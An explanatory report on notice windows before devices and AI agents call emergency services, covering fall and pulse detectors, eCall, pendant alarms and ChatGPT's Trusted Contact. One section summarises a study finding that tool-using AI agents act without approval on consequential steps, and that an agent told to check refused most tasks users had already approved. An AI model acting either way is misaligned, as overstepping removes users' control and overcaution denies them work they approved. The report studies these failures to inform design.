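# Notice windows before autonomous agents call for emergency help

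## What happens between an alarm and an emergency call

A notice window is the time between an agent's warning to its user that it will call for emergency help and the call itself. During this window, the user can cancel, or veto, the call. The window is often called a "grace period" in medical studies and an "abort window" in alarm standards. An agent here is any system that can detect a possible emergency and act on it without a command, from a smartwatch to an AI assistant.

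Notice windows exist because detectors make mistakes. A longer window gives more people time to cancel a false alarm, but it also delays help for everyone who needs it.

Falls among older people are a good example of the problem, partly because they are so common. *Retrospective analysis of two English ambulance service records* (Gunson, Gordon and colleagues) reports that about 700,000 emergency ambulance calls a year in the UK, a tenth of the total, concern older adults who have fallen. *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients* (Kuczawski, Sampson and colleagues, 2026) reports that around one in three people over 65 falls each year, and about one in five of those stays on the floor for more than an hour. Clinicians call this a "long lie", and it can lead to dehydration, pressure sores and muscle damage. Older alarms had a button, but *Methods for the Real-World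 Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which 80% of fallers did not or could not press it. Automatic detectors don't need a button press, but they produce false alarms.

### From the fall to the ambulance

If an 80-year-old woman who lives alone and wears an Apple Watch falls hard in her kitchen, she may have tripped, fainted or gone into cardiac arrest. A fall that only bruises her hip can jolt her wrist in the same way as a fall caused by cardiac arrest. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* (2026) describes a real cardiac arrest in which the wearer fell 8 to 10 seconds after losing a pulse and then lay still.

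Next, the watch has to detect the fall. Apple warns that it cannot detect all falls and that it can mistake vigorous activity for one. If the watch misses the woman's fall, the notice window never starts, so its length makes no difference to her.

Most designs then look for confirmation before going further. After a hard fall, they check whether the person is still. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes three checks that the watch runs in sequence. First, the optical pulse signal must drop suddenly while the arm is still. Next, a machine-learning model must rate a loss of pulse as probable. Finally, extra lights and sensors must fail to find even a weak pulse. Shah and Sunshine justify the repeated checks on the grounds that loss of pulse is rare and a mistaken call has consequences.

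The notice window opens next. *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates* (Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues, 2026) places it after the algorithm's detection and before anyone notifies the emergency services. In the woman's case, the Apple Watch taps her wrist and sounds an alarm straight after the fall, but it starts the 30-second countdown to a call only once she has been still for about a minute. The call therefore comes about a minute and a half after the fall, and comparing devices by their countdowns alone would miss most of that delay.

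During the countdown, the Apple Watch's alert grows louder so that someone nearby may hear it. The wearer can tap Cancel. If nobody does, the watch calls the emergency number, plays a recorded message about a hard fall and gives the wearer's coordinates. Apple tells users who don't need help to stay on the line and explain. This gives them another chance to call off help, but it takes up a call handler's time.

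The agent has little control over what follows. The dispatch centre, which answers emergency calls and sends out crews, has to pick up. In England, this took an average of 6 seconds in July 2026, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026). The US target is to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds, according to the National Emergency Number Association's *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*.

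Then someone has to work out what is wrong and where. In New York City, a police operator takes the address and transfers the call to a medical dispatcher at the fire department, who asks scripted questions. The answers determine the call's severity grade, which determines which ambulances go. For the most serious calls, this processing took 2 minutes 36 seconds on average in fiscal 2024, and another 8 minutes 16 seconds passed between dispatch and arrival, according to the New York City Independent Budget Office's *Trends From a Decade* (2026). The fire-safety magazine NFPA Journal (2023) reported that US centres that followed a published standard needed 1 minute 18 seconds to process a call, while centres that followed none needed nearly 7 minutes.

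The woman's wait for an ambulance then depends heavily on the category call handlers give her call. Mean arrival times in England in July 2026 were 8 minutes for category 1, the most urgent, just under 30 minutes for category 2, and 1 hour 51 minutes for category 3. Kuczawski and colleagues note that call handlers may give a fall without life-threatening symptoms a low priority. If she can't speak, they have little information beyond the recorded message.

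On these figures, a 30-second window is about 6% of a category 1 wait and less than half a percent of a category 3 wait. These percentages compare only time, and a 30-second delay does far more harm to someone without a pulse than to someone with a sprained wrist.

### Four outcomes, and who is harmed in each

An alarm is either real or false, and somebody either cancels it or doesn't.

| | The user cancels | Nobody cancels |
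|---|---|---|
| **Real emergency** | No call. The user goes without help. | The agent calls. Help arrives, later by the length of the window. |
| **False alarm** | No call. The user loses a moment's attention. | A false call. The dispatch centre, and perhaps a crew, lose time. |

A false alarm that the wearer cancels is harmless if it happens once a year. If it happens often, she may stop wearing the watch, which leaves her with no detector. False calls to the emergency services can also harm other people. Hup and colleagues expect them to overburden the services and discourage the volunteers whom some services send to cardiac arrests. Another caller may have to wait while a crew responds to a false call.

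When the emergency is real and the call goes through, the system has worked as designed, but the notice window has still delayed the woman's call without benefiting her. The delay is there so that other wearers, and she herself on other days, can cancel the call when the alarm is false.

The worst outcome for the user is cancelling the call during a real emergency. She might do this because she is confused or embarrassed, or she might press the button by reflex. A longer window doesn't prevent this and gives her more time to cancel.

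Some cancellations after a genuine fall are sensible, however. Roughly 6% of older adults' falls cause fractures, according to Broadley and colleagues, and many people who fall get up again. A study of fall detectors counts every detected fall as a success, but if the woman fell, got up and carried on as normal, a call for help would have been a false alarm. Someone who is uninjured but can't get off the floor, on the other hand, does need help. Accuracy figures for fall detection are therefore a weaker guide than they seem to how often an ambulance would be useful.

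### What the agent does if nobody answers

Every agent that gives notice before calling for emergency help needs a default for when no one answers, which can be either to place the call or not to.

The old alarm button is the plainest example of staying quiet, because it makes no call unless someone presses it. *Une ontologie pour les systèmes multi-agents ambiants dans les villes intelligentes* (Aky, Payet and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite rule in a fictional case of a wheelchair user who falls. A software agent gives the user a set time to cancel, then alerts a carer and the emergency services when the time runs out or as soon as the user confirms the need for help.

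When the wearer ignores the Apple Watch's alert after a fall, the watch makes no call if they are moving, but counts down and then calls for help if they are still. This assumes that a person who can move can also answer. That seems reasonable for most falls, though someone who can move an arm may still be unable to get up or too confused to use the screen.

Designers also choose what counts as silence. On Google's watch, either a button press or a purposeful arm movement clears the check-in, so fewer people are counted as silent and their silence is stronger evidence of an emergency.

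The default also determines who benefits from a longer window. If the agent calls when no one responds, a longer window gives people more time to stop the call. If it calls only after someone says yes, an injured person has more time to answer, but an unconscious person gains nothing.

### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that a detector catches. People tend to ask for this figure first, but it doesn't measure how many of the alarms are real. An invented example in round numbers shows why.

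Suppose 10,000 people each wear a detector for 100 days, for a total of one million days of wear, and 100 of those days contain an emergency. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 90 of the 100. It raises no alarm on 99% of the 999,900 days without an emergency, but the other 1% produce about 10,000 false alarms. Of the roughly 10,090 alarms in total, fewer than one in a hundred are real.

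That last share is the base rate, the proportion of alarms that are real emergencies before the user has had a chance to respond. Statisticians more often use "base rate" for the frequency of the emergency itself, and Broadley and colleagues call the share of alarms that are real "precision". Perfect sensitivity would barely raise this share, since it would add ten real alarms and remove no false ones. Cancellation would do much more to reduce false calls. If users cancelled 95% of the false alarms, 500 false calls would be left, against at most 90 real ones. Most calls would still be false, but the two numbers would be much closer.

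*Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (2017) tested a detector built on a standard statistical classifier, using 214 hours of sensor data from nine care-home residents. The detector caught the only fall and gave ten false alarms. One fall is far too few to establish the detector's sensitivity, but ten false alarms in 214 hours is a lot.

False alarm rates are easier to judge per user-year, which is one person wearing a device for a year or twelve people wearing it for a month each. Ten false alarms in 214 hours would come to about 410 per user-year if that rate continued around the clock.

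The more familiar measure is specificity, the share of non-emergencies that a detector correctly ignores, but it depends on what counts as one non-emergency. Hup and colleagues calculate that a cardiac-arrest detector with a specificity of 99.9% per minute gives 526 false alarms per user-year, because a year has 525,600 minutes. By the same method, they convert Google's lower figure of 99.6% into 1.43 false alarms per user-year, because Google's unit is a whole day. Broadley and colleagues describe a fall-detection study in which the same detectors had a specificity between 0.83 and 0.91 under a strict definition of a non-fall and at least 0.98 under a loose one. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (2020), a specificity of 95.5% meant more than five false alarms an hour.

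When an emergency is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Cardiac arrest outside hospital affects 50 to 100 people per 100,000 each year, according to *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* (2026). If 100,000 people wore a detector with 526 false alarms per user-year, they would get over 52 million false alarms a year and at most 100 real ones. Serious falls are much more common, which is one reason a rule that suits a fall detector may not suit a pulse detector.

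A figure per user-year also needs a label showing whether it was measured before or after the notice window. The 526 counts alarms before anyone could cancel them. Shah and Sunshine count calls that went out after the check-ins, and found one errant call in over 21 years of wear. That rate is very low, although it rests on a single event, and it would still mean around 46,000 false calls a year from a million wearers. The same watch caught 67% of simulated pulse losses in *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, the journal article behind Google's account. Hup and colleagues suggest that a designer could loosen the detector to catch more arrests and rely on users to cancel the extra false alarms during the window.

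### Four views on who decides, and how long to wait

Apple's watches also contact the emergency services after a severe car crash, according to Apple's *Fall Detection*. The question of what should happen between an alarm and an emergency call now also arises for other agents, such as a robotaxi whose passenger has stopped responding, or an AI assistant that acts through a user's accounts and could send a message or place a call on signs of danger.

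There are four main views on what an agent should do after an alarm. The first is that it should call only if the user says yes, and not if the user doesn't respond. The second is that a trained person should check the alarm before contacting the emergency services. The third, which Apple and Google follow in their watches, is that the agent should count down briefly and then call. The fourth is that the agent should set the wait for each alarm instead of using one countdown for everyone, based on the chance that the alarm is real, the harm that delay would do, and the chance that this user will cancel if it is false.

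People who hold these views disagree about facts as much as about values. They disagree about how much harm a minute of delay does, and the answer differs between a stopped heart and a broken hip. They also disagree about whether silence suggests that the person is unconscious or just isn't wearing the watch, and about how bad a false call is. Where an agent has learned its timing policy (the rule for whether to give notice, how long to wait and when to call), they disagree about whether anyone can test that rule well enough to trust it in a real emergency.

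## The case for calling only when the user says yes

An emergency call is hard to take back. It brings strangers into the user's home, reveals the user's location and often something about their health, and can leave them with a bill. A competent adult also has the right to refuse an ambulance, even when everyone around them thinks they need one. Supporters of requiring consent conclude that an agent should ask the user and wait for a yes before calling.

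The death of Kenneth Chamberlain, a 68-year-old with a medical alarm in White Plains, New York, shows the danger of treating silence as a yes. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *U.S. Attorney's Office Closes Investigation Into The Death Of Kenneth Chamberlain* (2018), his alarm company received an alert from his apartment at about 5 a.m. on November 19, 2011. An operator called him through the alarm's console, got no response and rang the police. Seltzer and Taub (2023), in *White Plains officials agree to $5 million settlement with Kenneth Chamberlain's family*, report that his alarm necklace had gone off by accident. When officers banged on his door, he told the operator "I did not call them and I am not sick". The operator tried to cancel the call, but the police dispatcher replied that the officers had to make sure he was not in distress.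 About an hour later they forced the door, and one of them shot him dead. The officers said he had come at them with a knife. Prosecutors brought no charges, and a civil jury found the city and the officer not liable, but the city later agreed to pay his family $5 million.

This is one extreme case, and what the police did after they arrived mattered far more than the alarm. But it shows how refusing before a call differs from refusing after it. A veto during a notice window stops the call. Chamberlain refused some 25 minutes after the alert, when other people had begun to act on what they saw as their own duties. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Chamberlain v. White Plains*, the operator did complete a call to cancel the police. The court counted that cancellation against the officers' claim of legal immunity for entering, but it ruled years after Chamberlain's death.

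Most unwanted calls do much less harm. Amazon sells a helpline, Urgent Response, to users of its Alexa voice assistant. According to Amazon's *Urgent Response FAQs*, the helpline receives the user's name, phone number and address, plus any medical conditions and home-access details the user has entered, and may pass these on to police, fire or ambulance crews. Some local services charge for false calls, and Amazon leaves the user to pay.

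### Pendants and voice assistants

The medical alarm pendant is the oldest device built on this view. Stokke (2016), in *The Personal Emergency Response System as a Technology Innovation*, a review of 33 studies, dates its launch to the late 1970s and reports about 1.4 million users in the UK. The wearer presses a button on a necklace or wristband, which sends a radio signal to a base unit in the home, and the base unit connects to a call centre. De San Miguel, Lewin and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring risk profiles and emergency frequency of purchasers and non-purchasers*, describe an Australian service in which a trained operator then looks up the wearer's medical history, decides on a response and stays on the line until help arrives. That help may be a relative or friend the wearer named when signing up.

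However, pressing a button is not always a request for help. Janovský, Maška and Hána (2024), in *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, counted 4,409 alarms from 216 older Czech users over two years. Users triggered 4,109 of them by pressing a button, and fall sensors triggered the other 300. The monitoring centre classed 2,438 alarms as accidental and had to intervene in only 732. Even if every sensor alarm was accidental, more than half of the button presses were too. Pendant services can tolerate this because an operator speaks to the wearer before sending anyone. An agent that dialled the emergency number at every press would make many false calls.

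Alexa follows the same pattern with a voice command in place of the button. Amazon's *What is Alexa Emergency Assist?* explains that a subscriber says "Call for help" to reach a helpline agent, who can request an ambulance, and that by default Alexa does not dial emergency numbers such as 911. If Alexa recognises the sound of a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm while the subscriber is away from home, it notifies them but still leaves them to decide whether to call the helpline.

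The helpline also doesn't send crews until someone describes the emergency. If the call drops before that, the helpline agent may ring back. If nobody answers, the agent tries up to three emergency contacts and asks them for permission to send help. This already relaxes the rule that the user must say yes, because a contact can give permission instead.

### An AI agent that prepares the call and asks

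Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue for a similar rule for AI agents that can use software tools. They write that developers score these agents mostly on finishing tasks, which rewards going ahead without approval. They propose a pause before any consequential step that the user has not clearly approved. The agent prepares the step, tells the user exactly what it will do and what the effects will be, and goes ahead only after a clear yes. The organisation deploying the agent decides in advance which steps need a pause, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive or be talked into treating a risky step as routine. Software outside the model enforces the pause by intercepting the step, and a second model checks whether the user has said yes.

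After a fall, the agent would have the address and details ready, tell the user that it is about to call an ambulance and what it will say, and then need only one word from them to go ahead. This preparation saves time if the user agrees and has no downside if they refuse.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 simulated office tasks in personnel and server administration, such as paying a bonus or deleting a database. In 120 of the tasks, the agent lacked some information, an approval or a way to check its work. In the other 24, the user had already approved the step. With the enforcing software in place, the agents held back in 87.5% to 91% of the 120 tasks and went ahead in 75% to 92% of the 24 approved ones.

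The second range is the worrying one for emergencies, because the agents failed to act on between two and six of the 24 approvals they already had. Written instructions alone could produce far worse results. GPT-4o carried out 19 of the 24 approved tasks when it had no instruction to check, but only one when it was told to make sure that users wanted to proceed. An agent like that might respond to "yes, call an ambulance" by asking whether the user is sure. The enforcing software largely fixed this problem, but the comparison overstates the software's effect because the agents in that test were also told not to ask again after a yes.

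Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian set no limit on how long the agent should wait for approval, and they don't say what it should do if time is running out and the user hasn't answered. An agent that cannot settle the matter hands it to a human operator, but they don't specify when, or what happens if the operator is slow. Waiting does little harm in their tasks, since a bonus can go out a day late, and their scoring treats a pause as the safe result whenever approval is missing. Their main reason for pausing is that an agent's actions can be irreversible. In a cardiac arrest, however, an ambulance crew can usually turn back, while waiting can cause brain damage that is often permanent.

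### People who had an alarm and did not use it

A rule that depends on people asking for help fails when they don't ask. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) is the best-known evidence that many don't. The study followed 110 people over 90, most of them in Cambridge, for a year or until death. Participants or their carers reported falls by phone or in weekly returns, and a nurse then phoned or visited to ask how long the person had been on the floor and whether they had called for help. Sixty-six people fell a total of 265 times.

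In 143 of those falls, the person was alone and could not get up. Some kind of alarm was available in 141 of them, but in 113 (80%) the person did not use it to call for help. In 38 of the 141 falls, the person was on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of those 38 nobody had used the alarm.

The 80% figure needs careful interpretation because it covers call bells and pull cords as well as pendants. It also includes care homes, where residents did not use the alarm in 62 of 66 falls but staff usually found them within the hour. In ordinary homes and sheltered housing, people did not use the alarm in 51 of 75 falls, or about two-thirds, which is still a high proportion. The participants were also exceptionally old, and about a third had severe cognitive impairment.

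Asking for help seemed to work for people who managed it. Of the 28 falls in which the person used the alarm, only one or possibly two led to an hour or more on the floor. In one of these falls, a care-home resident needed over an hour to crawl round the bed to the call bell. People who used the alarm may also have been more alert or less badly hurt than those who didn't, so the alarm may not be the only reason so few spent that long on the floor.

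People gave different reasons for not using an alarm. One person had taken the pendant off for bed, left it out of reach on the bedside table and lay on the floor all night. Another pressed a pendant that did not work because of a power cut the day before. A carer found one woman on the floor, confused and wrongly believing she had set off her alarm. Others were wearing the alarm but chose not to use it. One wanted to get up without help, and another was afraid of ending up in hospital.

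In the last two cases, adults who could have called chose not to, and a supporter of asking first would want an agent to respect that. The woman who thought she had pressed the button wanted help and didn't get it. Fleming and Brayne do not count how many people fell into each group, so we cannot tell from their 80% how often people chose not to call. They found that severe cognitive impairment raised the odds of lying on the floor for an hour or more about eightfold, with a wide margin of error (2 to 31). They infer that the most impaired people are probably the least likely to summon help.

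### Newer studies of pendants

Results are better among people without dementia. For *Personal emergency alarms* (2017), De San Miguel, Lewin and colleagues made monthly phone calls for a year to 157 pendant buyers in Western Australia, whose average age was nearly 83, and to 65 people who had asked about a pendant but not bought one. The buyers had 58 emergencies at home with nobody else present, and they called for help by pendant or phone in 49 of them. Across all 83 emergencies at home, they used the pendant in 27, about a third. That share looks similar to the Cambridge result, but somebody else was present in another 25 emergencies, and the buyer phoned for help in 22.

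Three buyers nevertheless spent an hour or more on the floor, and all three were wearing the pendant. One drifted in and out of consciousness, forgot that she had it on and reached a phone after three hours. Another wanted to wait until he could get up by himself, which took two hours. The third did not want an ambulance, so she crawled to the telephone to ring her neighbour, unaware that the alarm service could have done that for her. Three people are too few to generalise from, but only the first person's condition clearly prevented her from asking for help. The third might well have said yes to an agent that offered to ring her neighbour.

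The problem is much worse among people with dementia. *Access to, use of, and experiences with social alarms* (Puaschitz, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2023) studied people with dementia living at home in Norway. In a small set of interviews, 54% did not know they had an alarm and 46% were not wearing it. Stokke also reports a German survey in which 24% of users never wore the pendant and 83% of those who fell did not activate it, though only about a fifth of the people approached replied. *Beyond Adoption* reports that among UK users, not pressing the alarm when carers thought they should have was more common than pressing it without need.

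### What asking first can fix

Pendant studies are an imperfect guide to an agent that asks before calling. A pendant wearer has to remember the device, reach it and decide to start a call, whereas a user whose agent detects the fall and asks aloud only has to answer. That should help the person whose pendant was on the bedside table and the woman who believed she had already pressed hers. None of these studies tested such an agent, so their results don't show how many more people would get help.

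Speaking is easier than reaching a button, but a voice check-in has its own weaknesses. Alexa speakers need mains power and an internet connection, so a power cut that disables a pendant can disable them too. The call through Chamberlain's console was a voice check-in, and he did not respond, though he later said he was not sick.

Pendants that detect falls are another answer. Age UK's *Digital Fall Alarm* costs £28.49 a month before tax and has a sensor that calls for help when it detects a fall. This lets a wearer who cannot press the button reach an operator, but the device calls without the wearer's yes. It also has to be worn. Carers in *Exploring the Needs and Requirements of Informal Caregivers of Older Adults* reported that people with cognitive impairment often took wearable fall alarms off at night, when they might get up to use the toilet. Price matters too, as 34 of 44 non-buyers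 in the Australian study who rated cost as a reason called it very important.

### Saying yes in advance

The most important reply is that users can say yes in advance. While setting up a device, they could agree that it should call for help if it detects a hard fall and they don't answer. They could also choose whom it calls and what information it shares.

Some people already arrange in advance for others to help them in an emergency. Users of pendant alarms in the UK usually have a key box installed so that a rescuer can get in, and ChatGPT users can name a Trusted Contact. *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* describes cameras that alert staff to falls in six Californian homes for people with memory loss. The cameras were installed in the bedrooms of residents who had consented, as had their families.

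Consent in advance could fit the scheme in *Designing for Doubt*, with changes. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want users to approve a specific action, so a box marked "act in emergencies" would probably be too vague. An instruction to ring a neighbour and then an ambulance after an unanswered fall alert comes much closer to a specific approval. They also recommend that the second model, which checks for approval, read only the user's latest message. Such a checker would miss consent given at set-up a year earlier. The version in their experiment, however, read the whole conversation.

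Once a user has consented in advance, the agent behaves like one that counts down and then calls. The two views then differ only on people who never made the choice and on how much a choice made at set-up should cover. Chamberlain had subscribed to an alarm service, but that did not mean he wanted armed police at his door. People also change their minds, and someone with dementia may forget agreeing, or may never have been able to agree without a relative's help.

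A better question or an easier button doesn't help a user who is unconscious. In a cardiac arrest, the user loses consciousness within seconds, and an agent that waits for a yes will wait indefinitely unless the user agreed beforehand or somebody else is in the room. Alexa's fallback of asking the emergency contacts wouldn't help either, because it starts only after someone has called the helpline.

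A supporter can accept this as a consequence of leaving the decision with the user, who is no worse off than without the device. That position is hard to hold once the agent has detected a stopped pulse. Doctors treat unconscious strangers without asking because they assume most would want it, although some people have refused resuscitation in advance. If a designer makes the same assumption about users who left the question blank, the agent no longer calls only when the user says yes. Otherwise, the designer has to accept that some of those users will die even though the device detected the emergency.

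## The case for letting a trained person check the alarm

Human review is another way to help a user who can't say yes. Its supporters want the alarm to go first to a trained person, who can speak to the user, listen for background sounds, read the agent's data and then decide whether to send help. This person can make that decision even if the user can't answer, and has a chance to notice if the detector was wrong.

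Trained operators already check pendant alarms this way, and the Czech monitoring centre had to intervene in only about one alarm in six. But an operator who hears nothing, as in Kenneth Chamberlain's case, may have little more information than the device does.

### From the crash sensor to the operator

Much of the data on human review comes from eCall, the European system that makes a car call the emergency services after a crash. *Regulation (EU) 2015/758 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) made eCall compulsory in new types of car and light van from 31 March 2018. *Spoiler Alert* (Reed, 2025), a review for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, explains how the system works.

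A car starts an eCall automatically when its sensors detect a severe collision, such as one that sets off an airbag. Occupants can also start one by pressing an SOS button. The car then calls the emergency number (112 in the EU, 999 or 112 in the UK) and sends a data message of at most 140 bytes, about the size of one text message. The message contains the vehicle's identification number, last three locations and direction of travel, the time, and the number of passengers wearing seat belts.

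The car also opens a voice line to the dispatch centre so an operator can ask what happened and whether anyone is hurt. In the UK, the telecoms company BT answers first and decides whether to connect the call to the police, ambulance, fire or coastguard service. If nobody in the car can speak, the operator should still know where the car is.

Some manufacturers route eCalls to a private service centre. Its staff speak to the occupants and contact the public dispatch centre only if they think the emergency is real. Under the EU regulation, cars with a private service must also have the free public one, and the owner can choose between them.

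OnStar, a General Motors subscription service, uses its own advisers in the same way. After a crash, the car connects to an adviser, who asks the occupants how they are. If they need help, or are injured and can't respond, the adviser contacts the dispatch centre and gives the car's location, according to *Advanced Crash Data Used to Predict Auto Crash Severity*, an article from the American College of Emergency Physicians. OnStar's *Automatic Crash Response* lists plans from $19.99 a month.

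The adviser also has software that estimates whether anyone in the car has at least a 20% chance of a severe injury. It uses the car's change in speed, the direction and number of impacts, seat-belt use, the type of vehicle, and the occupants' age and gender, which the adviser asks for. The estimate is mainly meant to help crews choose the right hospital, but crash data can also help the adviser interpret silence, which is more worrying after a violent impact than after a bump in a car park.

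### Why occupants cannot cancel an automatic call

Most of the devices described so far let the user stop a call, but cars with eCall generally don't if the crash sensors started it. Tesla's *Emergency Call*, a page of the Model S manual, says that occupants can cancel only a call they started by hand, and only during a countdown on the touchscreen. After that, only the person who answers can end it. Kia's *Automatic accident reporting* says that an automatic call stays connected until the emergency operator ends it, even if someone presses the SOS button.

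This extends beyond two manufacturers. CEN's *Intelligent transport systems*, a European test standard that CEN withdrew in April 2025, included tests to confirm that occupants could not end an eCall, whether a sensor or a person had started it. Drivers may still have a short chance to cancel before the call connects. According to *What to do in an emergency* in Kia's EV6 manual, a driver who presses the button by mistake can cancel by pressing it again within three seconds.

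An automatic eCall has no notice window, and the driver cannot veto it. An unhurt driver can tell the operator, who decides how to respond. This stops a dazed person from cancelling a call they need and avoids the delay of a countdown, but somebody has to answer every false alarm.

A dispatcher can check an alarm quickly. In Finland, most accidental presses of the SOS button took up a dispatcher's line for less than 20 seconds, which is shorter than the Apple Watch's countdown. In a real crash, the dispatcher would have to ask what had happened anyway, so checking the alarm adds little to the injured person's wait.

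### How many false alarms the operators remove

Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues (2026) examined 19,886 incidents in which a Finnish dispatch centre received an eCall between April 2021 and September 2025 (*Impacts of the eCall System in Finland*). They classed 80.6% as invalid, meaning that the eCall needed no action or the dispatcher recorded no type of task for it.

The table divides the same incidents in two ways, first by how the eCall started and then by the route it took.

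| | eCall incidents | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Crash sensors started it | 2,905 | 55.3% |
| Somebody pressed the button | 14,024 | 94.0% |
| Start not recorded | 2,957 | 42.0% |
| Direct to the dispatch centre | 18,270 | 87.6% |
| Through a private service centre | 1,616 | 1.9% |

The gap between the last two rows is the best evidence for human review. Only 31 of the 1,616 eCalls that came through private centres were invalid. Those centres handled about 8% of the eCalls that reached dispatchers, but about 41% of the valid ones.

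Some of the gap could come from differences between the cars. Drivers may press the SOS button by accident more often in some brands, and Mesimäki and colleagues warn that the filtering may vary between manufacturers. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because more than half of even the automatic eCalls, which exclude accidental button presses, were invalid.

If cars using private centres produced false alarms in the same proportion as other cars, the 1,585 valid eCalls that those centres passed on would have come with about 11,200 invalid ones. The centres passed on only 31 invalid calls, which would mean that their staff stopped more than 99% of the false alarms. This estimate is rough because nobody counted the alarms that the private centres received.

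For the same reason, the study cannot show how many real emergencies the private centres missed. A centre could dismiss half of its real emergencies and still have a very low share of invalid calls among those it passed on. Anyone choosing between human review and a countdown needs to know both numbers.

Figures from other countries also show many false alarms, but they vary too much to give one reliable rate. *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025), from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), reports that 15 countries received 356,746 eCalls in 2024, of which 53,682 (15%) were for real emergencies. In Portugal, 98.3% of 15,626 eCalls were false. Malta received only 18 eCalls, all of them real. *eCall an update*, from CEPT, the association of European postal and telecoms regulators, reports that staff in France filtered about 12,000 eCalls in 2019 and passed only 3% to the emergency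 dispatch centre.

In the UK, about three-quarters of manual eCalls and one-third of automatic ones were false alarms in 2024. Reed explains that these are the calls BT did not connect to an emergency service. A real emergency that an operator wrongly dismissed would therefore count as a false alarm. The Finnish figures have a similar weakness, because the invalid calls include silent calls and dropped connections for which the dispatcher recorded no task type.

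A valid call doesn't always mean that someone was hurt. Of the eCalls that BT connected to an emergency service, over 95% went to the police and only about 2% to the ambulance service. Police may then have asked for an ambulance, but many of these calls probably concerned a damaged or stranded car.

### Delays, and calls that nobody answers

A private centre adds a step before the emergency call. Finnish dispatchers told Mesimäki and colleagues that eCalls routed through manufacturers, sometimes from abroad, could arrive after significant delays, and that often somebody else had already reported the crash. The study did not measure the delays, so they cannot be compared with a 30-second countdown.

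Poor data links make the delay worse. In the UK, staff at private centres read the car's data aloud to a BT operator, which takes time and allows mistakes. If the car's phone number is missing, BT has to forward the call under the private centre's number, which could mislead crews about where the crash happened. These are faults in how the organisations share data, and Reed notes that one large private provider already sends the full data electronically in more than 12 European countries.

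The decision is harder when nobody answers. The occupants may be unconscious, or the car may be empty. Finnish dispatchers have received eCalls from parked cars that a snow plough had disturbed, and from new cars that workers were loading onto trucks. If the dispatcher can't reach anyone by voice, the alert goes to the rescue service, which sends a crew unless it can confirm that there is no emergency. The dispatchers had no agreed limit on how long to keep trying first.

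Requiring better evidence would reduce wasted trips, but EENA objects that it would defeat one of eCall's main purposes, which is to get help to people who can't speak. The car's own call adds nothing if dispatchers wait for a witness to call too.

Frequent false alarms also pressure operators to wait for that second call. In 2023, a driver died in a crash near Romsey after his iPhone had automatically called 999. Hampshire's chief constable later wrote that false activations were common and that it was not appropriate to routinely send officers without supporting evidence. The coroner had called for a review of training and procedures, and the force has since changed how it responds. Reed's account doesn't show that a faster response would have saved the driver, but it does show that a person who has dealt with many false alarms may want strong evidence before acting on the next one.

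Human review also depends on training that operators may not have had. About 1,100 people received Reed's survey of emergency control-room staff about eCall, and nine replied. Only two of the nine had received formal training in handling such alerts, and five said they didn't see the car's data on their systems. Nine replies are weak evidence about the whole workforce, but they are a reason not to assume that the person checking an alarm has the skills or information to do it well.

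### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

A chatbot may detect danger from what a user writes rather than from a crash sensor. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) describes an optional feature for users who may be at risk of harming themselves. An adult user names another adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept.

If automated monitoring then detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It urges the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained people reviews the case. If they agree that the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, by text or in the app. The message says that self-harm came up and asks the contact to check in, without giving details of the conversation.

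OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. This gives the user notice and time to talk to the contact before the message arrives. The user does not appear to have a veto, since OpenAI mentions no button that stops the message at that point. Users can remove their contact in the settings at any time, but OpenAI doesn't say whether doing so during a review would prevent the message.

There is a good argument for not giving the user a veto here. Someone who cancels a fall alert has usually got up and knows they are fine, but someone planning suicide may cancel to stop anyone from intervening, so their objection is weak evidence that the alarm was false. The user has also agreed to the feature in advance, which answers part of the consent objection in the previous section.

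The monitoring may have misread a joke or a piece of fiction, and the user is best placed to explain. A trained reviewer can catch some of these mistakes, but the user loses some privacy when a stranger reads their conversation, even if the reviewer decides not to call for help.

An hour is also 120 times as long as the Apple Watch's countdown. That delay may be acceptable for a message asking a friend to check in, since the message doesn't replace an emergency call and ChatGPT still encourages users to contact crisis lines or emergency services when appropriate. It would be far too slow for someone who had already taken an overdose. The hour is a target, and OpenAI gives no figures for how long reviews actually take.

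### A counsellor between the chatbot and the dispatch centre

Trusted Contact does not alert the emergency services. A former dispatcher, writing for Police1, a news site for police officers, explains why a chatbot should not simply dial 911. The chatbot may not know the user's address, and hotel Wi-Fi or a private network can hide it. In the US, the call also has to reach the right local dispatch centre, which needs a number to ring back. And a system that mistakes song lyrics for a suicide note could send police to someone's home.

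An agent with access to a phone's location and number could solve some of these problems. But it would still have to judge what the user meant, and the article proposes giving that judgment to a crisis counsellor. When the chatbot detects a serious risk, it offers to connect the user to a counsellor by phone or text. The counsellor receives a short summary of the conversation and any personal details the user has agreed to share. They can then talk the user through the crisis, bring in a mobile crisis team or call 911.

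A trained counsellor who checks the alarm can often help without sending anyone, whereas a dispatcher who can't rule out danger may have to send police. If the counsellor does need emergency help, the dispatch centre receives an ordinary call from a person who can answer questions.

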